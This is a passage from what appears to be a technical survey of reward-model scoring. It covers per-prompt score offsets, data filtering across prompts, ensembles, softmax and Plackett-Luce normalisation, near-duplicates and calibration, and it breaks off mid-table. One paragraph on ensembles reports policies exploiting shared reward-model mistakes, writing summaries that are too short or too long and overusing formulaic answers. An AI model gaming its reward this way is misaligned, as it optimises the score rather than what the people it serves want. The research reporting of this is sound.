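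Platt scaling is better justified here than for pairs, because a single response has no order to reverse and the shift can correct the average offset. But one shift can't correct a C(x) that varies between prompts, which may partly explain Skywork's weak result. The models also differ in size and training, and the comparison doesn't separate these causes. On RM-Bench, where the task is to pick the better response to a prompt, Skywork's Brier score was about half the decision model's (0.079 against 0.160). C(x) cancels in that task, and Skywork was trained on preference pairs.

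The decision model's probabilities also worked as a training reward. Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated them on 1,024 answers from other language models, which lowered a raw probability of 50% to 36%, and then used them to train a small policy on mathematics problems. The policy's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for training on the true answers. The softmax judge was less well calibrated on the policy's own answers, with an ECE of 0.141 compared with 0.074 for the decision model, but training with it still reached 75.5%. With one run of each, the 1.3-point difference between the two trained policies was within the noise.

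The decision model's calibration depends on which answers the policy produces, even though the correctness of a finished answer doesn't depend on the policy that wrote it. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the policy usually failed, the model's average probability was 28%, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The model was also overconfident about code. Only 74% of the programs with a raw probability above 0.9 were correct, perhaps because the model read the code without running it. Recalibrating on 100 labelled programs reduced the expected calibration error for code from 0.142 to 0.090.

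## Can scores be compared across prompts or averaged across reward models?

Training on comparisons doesn't determine the constant C(x) that a reward model adds to every score for prompt x. This is harmless when only differences between scores for the same prompt matter, but it can change the outcome of other uses:

| Use of the scores | Can C(x) change the outcome? |
|---|---|
| Picking the best of n responses to one prompt | No |
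| Measuring accuracy on pairs of responses to the same prompt | No |
| Finding the best policy under the RLHF objective | No |
| Scoring each response relative to the average for its prompt | No |
| Comparing two policies' average rewards on the same prompts | No |
| Comparing average rewards on different prompts | Yes |
| Accepting every response above one threshold | Yes |
| Keeping the highest-scoring responses from many prompts | Yes |
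| Ranking responses to one prompt by the mean of several reward models | No |
| Ranking them by the minimum or median of several reward models | Yes |

Some reinforcement learning algorithms sample a group of responses to each prompt and reinforce those that score above the group's average. Subtracting the average removes C(x). Even without this step, C(x) doesn't change the average update. A basic policy-gradient update multiplies a response's reward by the gradient of its log-probability, so C(x) contributes on average

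Σ π(y|x) × C(x) × ∇ ln π(y|x) = C(x) × ∇ Σ π(y|x) = 0

because the probabilities always sum to one. A large C(x) can still make individual updates noisier.

Average reward is a safe measure of progress only if the prompts stay the same. In the running example, training with β = 1 raises the average reward from 0.51 to 0.98. Adding 5 to every score would raise both averages by 5 and leave the improvement at 0.47. But if the developer measured the second average on new prompts that differed from the old ones only in having a C(x) lower by 1, the average reward would fall from 0.51 to -0.02, even though the policy had improved just as much.

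Filtering has the same problem. Suppose D and E answer a second prompt and score 0.69 and 0. A developer who keeps the two highest-scoring of all five responses keeps A and B. Adding 2 to the scores of D and E changes no win probability within either prompt, but the developer now keeps D and E, with scores of 2.69 and 2.00, instead of A and B. If the developer used a threshold of 1 instead, the same change would raise the number of accepted responses from two to four.

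### Selecting responses from many prompts

Developers do filter training data this way, and *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tests how well it works. Its protocol pools the responses to many prompts, keeps the 30% with the highest scores, and averages the human ratings of those it keeps. It reports accuracy within prompts separately. The main test uses 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset where people rated responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Each prompt has four responses, so the protocol keeps 454 out of 1,512.

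The main analysis covers six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Three learned from pairwise preferences, which leave C(x) free, and the other three learned from ratings of single responses. Random selection would give an average rating of 2.83 and perfect selection 3.73. Selection by the reward models gave 3.20 to 3.33.

Part of this gain comes from picking the better responses to each prompt, which doesn't depend on C(x). To test whether the overall level of a prompt's scores also helped, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed it. They had two small language models write 12 other responses to each prompt as references, and subtracted their average score from every score for that prompt. This cancels C(x) and preserves the ranking within each prompt. If the level were only noise, removing it should improve selection.

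Instead, the average rating of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The largest drop was for Skywork-Reward-V2, where the subtraction replaced half of the selected responses. The new responses had an average rating of 2.65, compared with 3.31 for the ones they replaced, so the overall average changed by 0.50 × (2.65 - 3.31), or -0.33.

The three models that learned from pairwise preferences lost 0.15, 0.26 and 0.33 points, while the three that learned from ratings lost 0.07, 0.13 and 0.15. So the level of the scores was informative even for models whose training loss doesn't depend on it. Subtracting the reference scores removes real differences in quality between prompts as well as any arbitrary part of the level. The drop therefore means that the level contained more signal than noise, though some of it could still be arbitrary.

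The result held when the protocol kept from 10% to 70% of the responses, and for two Claude models acting as judges. On prompts with instructions that a program can check, the subtraction caused a drop of 6 to 11 percentage points in the share of selected responses that followed the instructions. On news summaries, the subtraction hurt five of the six models.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also ruled out the possibility that the scores only reflected each response's own rating. They averaged the scores of half of each prompt's responses and compared them with the average human rating of the other half. The correlation was 0.22 to 0.31 for the six reward models, not far below the correlation of 0.38 between two halves of the human ratings.

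But scores differ between prompts much more than human ratings do. On HelpSteer2, a later dataset, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in the six models' scores and about none of the variance in human ratings. On HelpSteer, they accounted for 45% to 65% of the variance in scores for all eighteen models tested and 26% of the variance in human ratings. We can't use these percentages to tell which model selects better responses, because a suitable choice of C(x) could produce any value from 0% to almost 100%.

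Most of the remaining possible improvement is also between prompts. Keeping each model's ranking within every prompt, but choosing the best number of responses to take from each prompt, would raise the average human rating by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the rankings within prompts as well would add only 0.04 to 0.06. Both estimates are probably too high, because only one person rated each response and a perfect selection would favor responses that happened to get high ratings.

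A fixed threshold did not transfer well to a different dataset. Thresholds that kept 30% of responses on half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 26% to 35% on the other half, but for five of the six models they kept 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2. The responses in HelpSteer2 may be better, but a developer who expected to keep 30% would still get a much larger dataset.

### How an undetermined offset can carry information

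It seems odd that the level of the scores is useful when the training loss ignores it. The likely explanation is that one network has to score the responses to every prompt. Suppose that each factual mistake halves a response's strength, which lowers its score by 0.69. The responses to an easy prompt contain zero and one mistakes, and those to a hard prompt contain three and four. Two rules fit the comparisons equally well:

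| Response | Rule 1: subtract 0.69 per mistake | Rule 2: count mistakes relative to the prompt's average |
|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, no mistakes | 0 | 0.35 |
| Easy prompt, one mistake | -0.69 | -0.35 |
| Hard prompt, three mistakes | -2.08 | 0.35 |
| Hard prompt, four mistakes | -2.77 | -0.35 |

The first rule is simpler because it doesn't depend on how many mistakes are typical for each prompt. A network that learns this rule will give scores that are comparable across prompts, although nobody trained it to do so.

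*Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* offers a similar explanation, which it calls speculation. Reward-model datasets usually contain many prompts with few responses each, so using a single scale for all prompts may help the network generalise. Another possibility is that annotators dislike some kinds of response, such as refusals, regardless of the prompt. Low scores for these responses would then give different prompts a common reference point.

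The paper's evidence is that average scores can be partly predicted from the prompt alone. Five language models each wrote 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts, and three reward models scored the responses. A linear model then predicted the average score from a numerical representation of the prompt. On new prompts, it explained 46% to 59% of the variance in average scores for one reward model, 29% to 45% for the second and 22% to 44% for the third. Some of this came from differences between broad categories such as coding and mathematics, and the predictions were usually less accurate within a category.

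If C(x) is predictable, it doesn't vary randomly from prompt to prompt, but it may still not measure quality. For example, a reward model that added a point to the score of every response to a cooking prompt would have a very predictable offset.

*Poolwise* tests this more directly by scoring the HelpSteer responses again with one fixed instruction in place of every prompt. Differences between prompts still accounted for 47% to 79% of the variance in the six models' scores, presumably because responses to the same prompt resemble each other in topic and style. But the correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating, which was between 0.40 and 0.58 with the real prompts, fell to between -0.03 and 0.15. The part of the level that tracks human ratings thus seems to depend on how well a response answers its actual prompt, as we would expect if the network had learned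 something like the first rule. The fixed instruction may also have made the scores less reliable, since it rarely fits the response.

The simplest rule may not compare responses fairly across prompts. If longer responses usually win, the network may learn to raise the score for each word. A perfect essay would then score higher than a perfect one-word answer to a different prompt, even if people would rate both at 4. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that all 17 models in one test scored responses to longer prompts lower on average, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, although human ratings barely differed. Keeping only the highest-scoring responses would leave too few of the longer prompts in the training data.

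### Training the level directly

Ratings of single responses can determine the level. If a reward model learns to predict ratings by minimising the squared error, its loss for one prompt splits into two parts:

average squared error = (variance of the errors) + (average score - average rating)²

For example, if two responses have ratings of 4 and 2 and the model gives them scores of 3 and 1, both errors are -1. The first part is zero because the gap between the scores is right, and the second part is 1 because both scores are 1 too low. Adding a constant to both scores changes only the second part.

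Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used this split to test whether learning the right level improves selection. They trained small language models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, on 5,239 prompts with four rated responses each. One version learned the correct average rating for each prompt, another learned averages that had been shuffled between prompts, and a third left out the second part of the loss. They trained each version five times and tested it on 1,123 new prompts. For the larger model, the results were:

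| Average ratings in training | Average rating of selected responses | Accuracy within prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.35 | 75.3% |
| Shuffled | 3.23 | 74.7% |
| Left out | 3.23 | 76.1% |

Random selection would give 2.85, so the gain over random selection was about a third larger when the model learned the correct averages than when they were left out. Learning them also made the model slightly worse at comparing responses to the same prompt. The smaller model showed the same pattern, with improvements of 0.10 and 0.12 points over the other two versions. A developer who chose between these versions by pairwise accuracy would pick the wrong one for filtering data.

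In a second experiment, on pairs of responses from HelpSteer2, the 1.7-billion-parameter version with correct averages selected responses rated 0.18 points higher than those a standard Bradley-Terry reward model selected. This comparison is harder to interpret because the versions also differed in accuracy within prompts and the two training methods used different settings.

Better selection hasn't yet led to a better policy. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fine-tuned one language model on data filtered by raw scores and another on data filtered after subtracting the reference scores. The two filtered datasets differed substantially, but AI judges didn't prefer either policy over the other. Each won only 50% to 51% of comparisons against the original model, so the fine-tuning may have been too weak to reveal a difference.

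Learning from absolute labels doesn't guarantee an advantage either. Peng and colleagues trained WildReward on users' satisfaction, and report that it is better than conventional reward models at predicting whether a user will react well to a response. But in the *Poolwise* test, the responses it selected had an average rating of 3.24, which is within the range of the six main models.

Scores can also correlate well with human ratings overall but compare responses to the same prompt poorly. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) examined an AI judge on 5,000 prompts with four responses each. The judge's scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall, but only at 0.27 within prompts. Picking the response it scored highest for each prompt gave 21% of the improvement over random picks that perfect picks would have given. The judge gave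 equal scores in 67% of pairs, and asking it to compare two responses directly recovered much of the lost improvement.

### Comparing language models

Scores can also help to choose which language model should answer a prompt. *Expected Reward Prediction* does this by estimating each language model's average reward on a prompt before the model writes anything. It then picks the model i with the highest value of

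predicted average reward of i - λ × cost of i

where λ sets how much reward the developer will give up to save money. C(x) adds the same constant to every language model's average on that prompt, so it can't change the choice.

C(x) also cancels in the predictions. Each language model has its own linear predictor, whose predictions are linear in its training targets. If the predictors are trained on the same prompts, adding C(x) to all their targets shifts their predictions for a new prompt by the same amount. The method would therefore work even if C(x) were unpredictable. But using a single λ means assuming that an extra point of reward is worth the same on every prompt, which comparisons don't establish.

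The method gave a better trade-off between reward and cost than sending every prompt to the same model or choosing a model at random. It also predicted which of two language models would get the higher score about as well as a classifier trained separately for that pair. The same reward model supplied the training targets and judged the results, so these tests measure how well the method maximises reward, and people might not prefer the chosen model's answers.

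Comparing language models that answered different prompts is riskier. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski randomly assigned one of four sets of prompts to each of five language models, then ranked the language models by average reward. In 0 to 12 of 20 such assignments, depending on the reward model, the ranking differed from the one based on all prompts. Some of these changes could reflect real differences in what each language model does well.

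### Combining several reward models

Developers may score responses with an ensemble of reward models, so that one model's mistake doesn't decide the outcome. Each reward model has its own C(x), and whether this matters depends on how they combine the scores. Suppose a second reward model disagrees with the first and prefers B to A. Adding 5 to its scores changes neither model's preference:

| | Score of A | Score of B | Higher |
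|---|---|---|---|
| First reward model | 1.79 | 1.10 | A |
| Second reward model | 0.00 | 1.00 | B |
| Mean | 0.90 | 1.05 | B |
| Minimum | 0.00 | 1.00 | B |
| Second reward model, plus 5 | 5.00 | 6.00 | B |
| New mean | 3.40 | 3.55 | B |
| New minimum | 1.79 | 1.10 | A |

The mean still favours B by the same amount, because the change adds 2.5 to both responses' mean scores. The minimum now favours A instead of B, because it always comes from the first reward model. If three reward models have very different offsets, the median always comes from the model with the middle offset, and the other two have no influence.

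This is why Eisenstein and colleagues added their penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair. The penalty leaves the gap alone if a prompt has only two responses, but with more than two it also affects the gaps. If annotators compare every pair of n responses equally often, the squared sums add up to

Σ (r_i + r_j)² = (n - 2) Σ r_i² + (Σ r_i)²

The last term pulls the average score towards zero, as intended. The term before it pulls every score towards zero, which also shrinks the gaps between them, so the penalty's coefficient has to be small.

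Because the penalty centres every prompt's scores, it also tends to remove the information that made the raw scores useful for filtering in *Poolwise*. A developer who trains an ensemble with this penalty should check the ensemble's scores against human ratings before using them to select data from many prompts.

Removing the offsets C(x) doesn't make an ensemble reliable. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task, starting from five versions of the same language model that differed only in their pretraining seed. The reward models were about equally accurate on data similar to their training data, but two with different starting points disagreed about the best of 16 responses more than half the time. The offsets can't cause this disagreement because they never change the ranking within a prompt.

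Ensembles of reward models with different starting points worked better than ensembles whose models shared one, and both worked better than a single reward model. But policies still exploited mistakes that all the models in an ensemble shared. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for overall quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answers.

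Offsets also matter when developers use an ensemble to measure uncertainty. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses one to decide which responses are worth labelling. For each prompt, 30 language models write responses, and an ensemble of small networks estimates each response's score and how uncertain that score is. One of the paper's methods picks the pair with the highest optimistic win probability, which it calculates by raising one response's score and lowering the other's according to their uncertainty. An AI judge then labels the pair.

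Melikidze and colleagues use the same penalty as Eisenstein and colleagues, with a coefficient of 0.01, because differences between the networks' offsets would otherwise count as uncertainty, as with the ensembles in *RewardUQ*. Training on the pairs this method selected improved a language model's average benchmark score by 0.120, compared with 0.046 for random pairs. They used the same coefficient throughout, so the result doesn't show how much the penalty contributed.

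Developers can also avoid the problem without a penalty by taking the difference between each network's scores for two responses before combining results across networks. C(x) cancels in each difference, so the spread of the differences measures real disagreement. To take a minimum or median over reward models, developers can first subtract each model's score for the same reference response, as the AND rule for helpfulness and harmlessness already does. The ranking may then depend on which reference response they choose.

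## What do scores normalised to sum to one mean when there are more than two options?

Softmax turns the scores of A, B and C into 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Developers also normalise scores in other ways, and the methods react differently when the scores or the set of responses change:

| Method | Original scores (1.79, 1.10, 0) | 1 added to each score | Each score doubled | C withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
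| Softmax | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 | 0.67, 0.33 |
| Score divided by the sum of the scores | 0.62, 0.38, 0 | 0.47, 0.36, 0.17 | 0.62, 0.38, 0 | 0.62, 0.38 |
| Min-max scaling | 1, 0.61, 0 | 1, 0.61, 0 | 1, 0.61, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Z-score | 1.12, 0.18, -1.31 | 1.12, 0.18, -1.31 | 1.12, 0.18, -1.31 | 1, -1 |
| Rank | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 |

Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest score and divides by the difference between the highest and lowest scores. Z-scoring subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation.

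Softmax suits Bradley-Terry scores because its output depends on the scale of the scores, which comparisons determine, but doesn't change when the same constant is added to every score, which comparisons can't detect. Every pairwise win probability can still be calculated from the output. For example, if softmax gives A 0.6 and B 0.3, A beats B with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3) = 2/3.

Dividing the raw scores by their sum gives shares that depend on the arbitrary convention used to fix the scores. If the strengths are set to sum to one, the scores are -0.51, -1.20 and -2.30, and dividing them by their sum gives 0.13, 0.30 and 0.57, so C, the worst response, gets the largest share. If the scores are instead set to sum to zero, the division is undefined.

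Min-max values and z-scores are unaffected by the offset and scale of the scores, but they depend on which other responses are in the set. B's min-max value drops from 0.61 to 0 when C is removed, although B is as good as before. With two responses, min-max scaling always gives the better one 1 and the worse one 0, whether people prefer the better one 51% or 99% of the time. Ranks stay the same under any increasing transformation of the scores, and therefore even under a wrong link function, but they discard the size of every gap.

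Softmax arithmetic keeps the ratio of A to B at 2 to 1 when C is removed. Reading A's score of 0.6 as a probability therefore assumes that judges would choose A and B in that ratio with or without C.

### Choosing one response from several

Suppose a judge sees all three responses at once and picks one. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed what is now called Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

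Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) leads directly to the softmax. Suppose pairwise comparisons give odds of 2 to 1 for A over B and 3 to 1 for B over C. Under IIA, the same odds hold when a judge chooses among all three responses, so the probabilities of picking A, B and C are in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1. They must sum to one, so they are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A's normalised score is therefore the probability that a judge picks A from these three responses.

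The Plackett-Luce model extends this to rankings. The judge picks a favourite from the whole set, then a favourite from the remaining responses, and so on, each time with probabilities proportional to the strengths. The chance of the ranking A, B, C is

6/(6 + 3 + 1) × 3/(3 + 1) = 0.45

The rankings that put A above B are A-B-C, A-C-B and C-A-B, with probabilities 0.45, 0.15 and 0.067. These sum to 0.667, which is A's Bradley-Terry probability of beating B, so the two models give the same pairwise probabilities.

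IIA also explains why the softmax uses exponentials. Pitis assumes that the odds between two options depend only on the gap in their utilities, through some increasing function f. With three options on offer, the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C must equal the odds of A over C, so

f(x) × f(y) = f(x + y)

for any gaps x and y. The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials. This is the step that requires at least three options.

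Pitis also defends IIA on practical grounds, because it lets developers add or remove options without recalibrating the relative preferences among the rest. Fang and colleagues note that critics often call the assumption too restrictive, but that it is still frequently used because it is mathematically convenient.

### Comparisons alone don't determine the three-way choice

Without IIA, the pairwise probabilities don't imply that judges pick A from the three responses 60% of the time. They don't even imply that 0.6 is A's chance of winning a contest made up of comparisons:

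| Way of finding a winner | A | B | C | No winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One choice from all three, under IIA | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Random knock-out | 0.619 | 0.298 | 0.083 | 0 |
| Beating both others in independent comparisons | 0.571 | 0.250 | 0.036 | 0.143 |

In the knock-out, two randomly chosen responses are compared and the winner is compared with the third. A sits out the first round a third of the time, and then has a 0.714 chance of winning the final. Otherwise it must beat both B and C, which it does with probability 2/3 × 6/7, or 0.571. A's overall chance of winning is therefore 0.619. If judges instead make all three comparisons, the results form a cycle 14% of the time, and no response beats both others.

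The probability of choosing A from all three responses could also differ from 0.6. Suppose judges have a ranking of the three in mind each time they choose, and pick the highest-ranked response on offer. To match the pairwise comparisons, B must be above A in 1/3 of these rankings and C must be above A in 1/7. If no ranking puts both B and C above A, then A comes top with probability 1 - 1/3 - 1/7, or 0.524. If every ranking with C above A also has B above A, then A comes top with probability 0.667. Both patterns are compatible with B beating C three quarters of the time. So even with unlimited pairwise comparisons, we can conclude only that the probability of choosing A from all three lies between 0.524 and 0.667.

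The usual way to get a single answer is to assume that judges' errors are independent and come from the same distribution. Even then, the answer depends on which distribution it is. Pitis cites John Yellott's 1977 proof that, with three or more options, such errors satisfy IIA if and only if they follow the Gumbel distribution. The proof requires a third option because a choice between two depends only on the difference between their errors, and more than one error distribution produces the same distribution of differences. Data that fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly therefore don't show that the errors are Gumbel.

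If judges' errors are normal and the gaps are again set so that A beats B two thirds of the time and B beats C three quarters of the time, judges pick A, B and C from the full set with probabilities of about 0.62, 0.30 and 0.075. C's chance is a quarter lower than under the softmax, although its chance of beating A alone differs by less than one percentage point. Detecting the difference in C's chance at two standard errors would take about 600 three-way choices, while telling the two link functions apart by comparing only A with C would take roughly 7,000 comparisons.

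### Near-duplicates

IIA fails most clearly when some options are nearly the same. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book. In his example, a listener prefers a recording of a Debussy quartet to either of two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony with probability 3/5, and is indifferent between the two Beethoven recordings. The strengths are 3, 2 and 2, so under Luce's axiom the listener chooses the Debussy with probability only 3/7 when all three are on offer. The axiom therefore implies that adding a second recording of the same symphony makes the listener more likely to choose Beethoven than Debussy. Later writers made the same point with a red bus and a blue bus.

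The same thing happens if someone adds an exact copy of A to the running example. The strengths become 6, 6, 3 and 1, so the two copies together have a normalised score of 12/16, or 0.75, whereas A alone had 0.6. A judge who sees the copies as one answer would still pick it 60% of the time. Pairwise comparisons don't reveal the problem, because the copies tie with each other and have the same chances against B and C, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

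Pitis considers a language model choosing among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The softmax gives the ten paraphrases together 91% of the probability and the other response 9%. If the paraphrases count as a single answer, there are two equally good answers, and each would get 50%.

The best policy under the RLHF objective avoids part of this distortion because it multiplies each exponentiated reward by the response's probability under the reference policy. If the reference policy gives each of the ten paraphrases a probability of 5% and the distinct response 50%, and all the rewards are equal, the best policy gives each of the two answers 50%. The result depends on the reference policy, which may itself give more probability to answers that it can phrase in many ways.

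**Nested logit** is the standard remedy in economics. It sorts the options into groups of similar ones, called nests, and applies the softmax first to the nests and then within the chosen nest. In terms of strengths, a nest competes with the others as if it were one option of strength

(Σ p_i^s)^(1/s)

where the sum covers the responses in the nest and s, which is at least 1, measures how similar they are. At s = 1 the strengths add up and the model is the ordinary softmax. As s grows, the nest's strength approaches that of its best member, so copies add less and less:

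| Similarity s | A and its copy together | Ten paraphrases together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Very large | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Nesting requires someone to decide which responses belong together and to put each response in exactly one nest. An answer that shares its facts with one response and its tone with another has no obvious nest. IIA also still holds within each nest.

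The similarity s must also be estimated from data, and pairwise comparisons leave its value ambiguous. Within a nest, the odds between two responses are (p_i/p_j)^s, so strengths of 6 and 3 would give odds of 4 to 1 if s is 2. But judges might also choose more consistently between similar responses because such responses are easier to compare, as in Xing's attention model. Choices among three or more responses would help to distinguish these explanations. Pitis knows of no work that develops RLHF with nested logit.

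### Training on choices among more than two responses

Most reward models learn from pairs of responses, but annotators can also pick a favourite from a longer list. Developers then usually train the model by maximising the Plackett-Luce probability of the chosen response, which assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) show in *RLHF and IIA* that training this way can reverse the scores.

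The experiment used a single prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 supplied concise answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, who looked for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. The simulated annotators picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, whether a query contained two or four responses.

Xu and colleagues trained one reward model on 800 pairs of answers and another on 800 sets of four, where each set had one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers. On new pairs, the model trained on pairs gave the preferred response the higher score about 70% of the time. The model trained on sets of four did so less than half the time, worse than guessing, and tended to score GPT-3.5 answers higher.

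The reversal occurs because the three informative answers split 70% of the choices in a set of four, getting about 23% each, while the concise answer gets 30%. Under IIA, the concise answer must then have about 1.3 times the strength of each informative one (0.30/0.233). But the annotators were choosing between two kinds of answer, and they preferred the informative kind by 70 to 30.

Xu and colleagues suggest converting a choice from a list into several pairwise choices, though they warn that this may have other flaws. In their example, the obvious conversion, which counts the chosen response as beating each of the other three, would fail in the same way. In 100 queries, the concise answer is chosen 30 times, which gives it 90 wins over informative answers. An informative answer is chosen the other 70 times, which gives 70 wins over the concise one. In the converted data, the concise answer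 would win 56% of these pairs, while annotators who saw only two responses would choose it about 30% of the time. Collecting real pairwise comparisons avoids this error.

Xu and colleagues also describe a failure that occurs even with pairs. In a method called inclusive learning, the policy's own response probabilities serve as the strengths, so the policy produces responses in proportion to their normalised scores. Suppose 60% of people prefer any wording of one idea to any wording of another. Each wording of the popular idea then has a strength of 3, compared with 2 for each wording of the other. If the popular idea has 10 possible wordings and the other has 100, the policy expresses the popular idea with probability

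(10 × 3)/(10 × 3 + 100 × 2) = 0.13

The policy expresses the less popular idea 87% of the time, even though every pairwise probability is correct. Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour long responses, because an idea that takes a thousand words has many more roughly equivalent wordings than one that takes ten. In their analysis, a penalty for moving away from the reference policy doesn't remove the effect when the less popular idea has enough wordings.

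### Near-duplicates can change the scores themselves

If one set of strengths fits every comparison, adding a copy of a response doesn't change the other responses' strengths, apart from any effect of regularisation. If no set fits, perhaps because annotators have different preferences, a copy can change the ranking. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang study this case in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025). They build on an earlier result that the usual regularised fit ranks responses by average win rate when every pair has equally many comparisons. Adding a copy changes the mix of opponents, which changes those averages.

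In the earlier example of a good, a middling and a bad response, the model ranked the middling response first because its average win rate was 64%, compared with 60% for the good response. Adding a copy of the middling response to the set leaves the good response's average at 60%, but lowers the middling response's average to 59% because it wins only half of its comparisons with the copy. The good response now ranks first, even though the copy adds no information about what people prefer.

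Procaccia and colleagues propose giving near-duplicates less weight in the training loss. They represent each response as a point in a space where similar responses lie close together. A response's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data, and they multiply the loss for each pair by both responses' weights. In their illustration, three responses sit at corners of a square and have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a fourth response is added close to one that had a weight of 0.375, the two together have a weight of only 0.42. They prove that, with this weighting, adding a copy changes the scores by an arbitrarily small amount if the copy is close enough to the original. The proof assumes that similar responses have similar values for every annotator and that the data give the true win rate for every pair.

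Procaccia and colleagues also tried the method on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With ordinary training, answers about romance had the highest average reward on the original data, but answers about art had the highest after near-duplicates were added. With the weighted loss, adding near-duplicates barely changed the averages. They designed the example to produce the problem, and say that it doesn't show how common such duplicates are in practice.

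A method can be robust to copies and still be inaccurate. In the example with the good, middling and bad responses, giving the middling response and its copy half weight each would restore the original ranking, which wrongly puts the middling response first.

Stable scores don't solve the problem with the softmax either. If A and its copy both keep a score of 1.79, their combined normalised score is still 0.75. Multiplying the strengths by the duplicates' weights before normalising would fix this. With half weight for each copy of A, the weighted strengths are 3, 3, 3 and 1, and the pair gets 0.6 again. Procaccia and colleagues tested a different use of the weights. Weighting the strengths also relies on the distance between responses matching what judges consider similar.

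### Are top-choice probabilities calibrated?

A model can give the correct probability for every pairwise comparison and still give the wrong probabilities for which option comes first. *Calibrated Preference Learning* gives an example in which all six rankings of three options are equally likely. A model instead assigns probability 1/3 to the ranking 1-2-3, 1/3 to its reverse, and 1/12 to each of the other four. It correctly gives each option a 1/2 chance of beating each of the others. But it gives options 1 and 3 a probability of 0.42 each of coming first, and option 2 a probability of 0.17, when the true probability is 1/3 for each.

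The paper finds a related problem in real data. Classifiers trained to predict people's pairwise preferences among films and among German political parties were well calibrated after Platt scaling. But when a version of Zermelo's method turned their pairwise probabilities into Plackett-Luce strengths, the resulting model was poorly calibrated. Some of the error may come from pairwise probabilities that no set of strengths could fit, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of IIA.

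The most direct test for reward models uses RewardBench 2, a benchmark that gives four responses to each prompt and marks one as correct. The test covered the Bradley-Terry reward models on the benchmark's leaderboard and excluded the "Ties" category, whose prompts can have several correct answers. For each remaining prompt, the four scores were converted into top-choice probabilities with the Plackett-Luce model. All the probabilities were then grouped into ten bins, and each bin's average was compared with the share of its responses that were correct.

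The appendix gives each option's probability of being the top choice as its reward divided by the sum of the four rewards. This is the Plackett-Luce formula if "reward" means a strength. The output of a Bradley-Terry reward model needs exponentiating first, because dividing raw scores by their sum gives results that depend on the scores' arbitrary offset.

Models with a lower ECE also tended to be more accurate. The relationship was strongest, though still imperfect, for the overall leaderboard score. Among the categories, it was strongest for safety and for "Focus", which tests whether a response stays on topic, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. The paper suggests that small mistakes in these last two categories can make a whole response wrong, so a model's confidence follows correctness less closely.

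This relationship doesn't have to hold. As with pairs, a model that gave every response the same probability, here 25%, would have an ECE of zero without identifying the correct one. Some differences in ECE between reward models may also come only from the scale of their scores, which temperature scaling could correct without changing accuracy.

Pooling all four probabilities also makes errors about the top choice look smaller. Suppose a model always gives its favourite a probability of 90% and splits the rest equally among the other three, but the favourite is correct only 60% of the time. The error is 30 percentage points for the favourite and 10 for each of the others, which averages to an ECE of 0.15.

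As in the pairwise benchmarks, the labels record which response is correct, not which one the judges would pick. Checking whether 0.6 is the chance that people pick A would require showing many judges A, B and C together and counting how many pick A.

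## Can normalised scores stand for the shares of people who hold each preference?

Normalised scores can be far from the shares of people who favour each response, even when the Bradley-Terry model predicts every comparison fairly well. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, C, B, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and nobody ever makes a mistake. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons gives these normalised scores:

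| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised score | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Share of people who rank it first | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |

C gets a third of the total although it is nobody's first choice. It even ranks above B, which 40% of people like best.

In this population, the same 60% of people prefer A to C, C to B and A to B, so the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the log-odds 0.41 in each comparison. Bradley-Terry scores cannot match all three, because they require the log-odds of A over B to be the sum of the other two, 0.81, which would make A beat B 69% of the time. The fitted model gives probabilities of 57% for A over C, 57% for C over B and 63% for A over B. Each is within about 3 percentage points of the truth, but C's normalised score is 33 points away from its share of first choices.

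C does well because the fit ranks responses by their average win rates, which are 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that ranking this way favours a compromise that no group strongly dislikes over a response with narrower but stronger support. C's normalised score of 0.33 isn't the share of people who want C, although producing C often might be a sensible policy for a divided population.

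### What comparisons reveal about first choices

A better model of the same comparisons wouldn't solve the problem, because very different populations can produce the same results. In each of these three, A beats B, A beats C and C beats B exactly 60% of the time:

| Population | A first | B first | C first |
|---|---|---|---|
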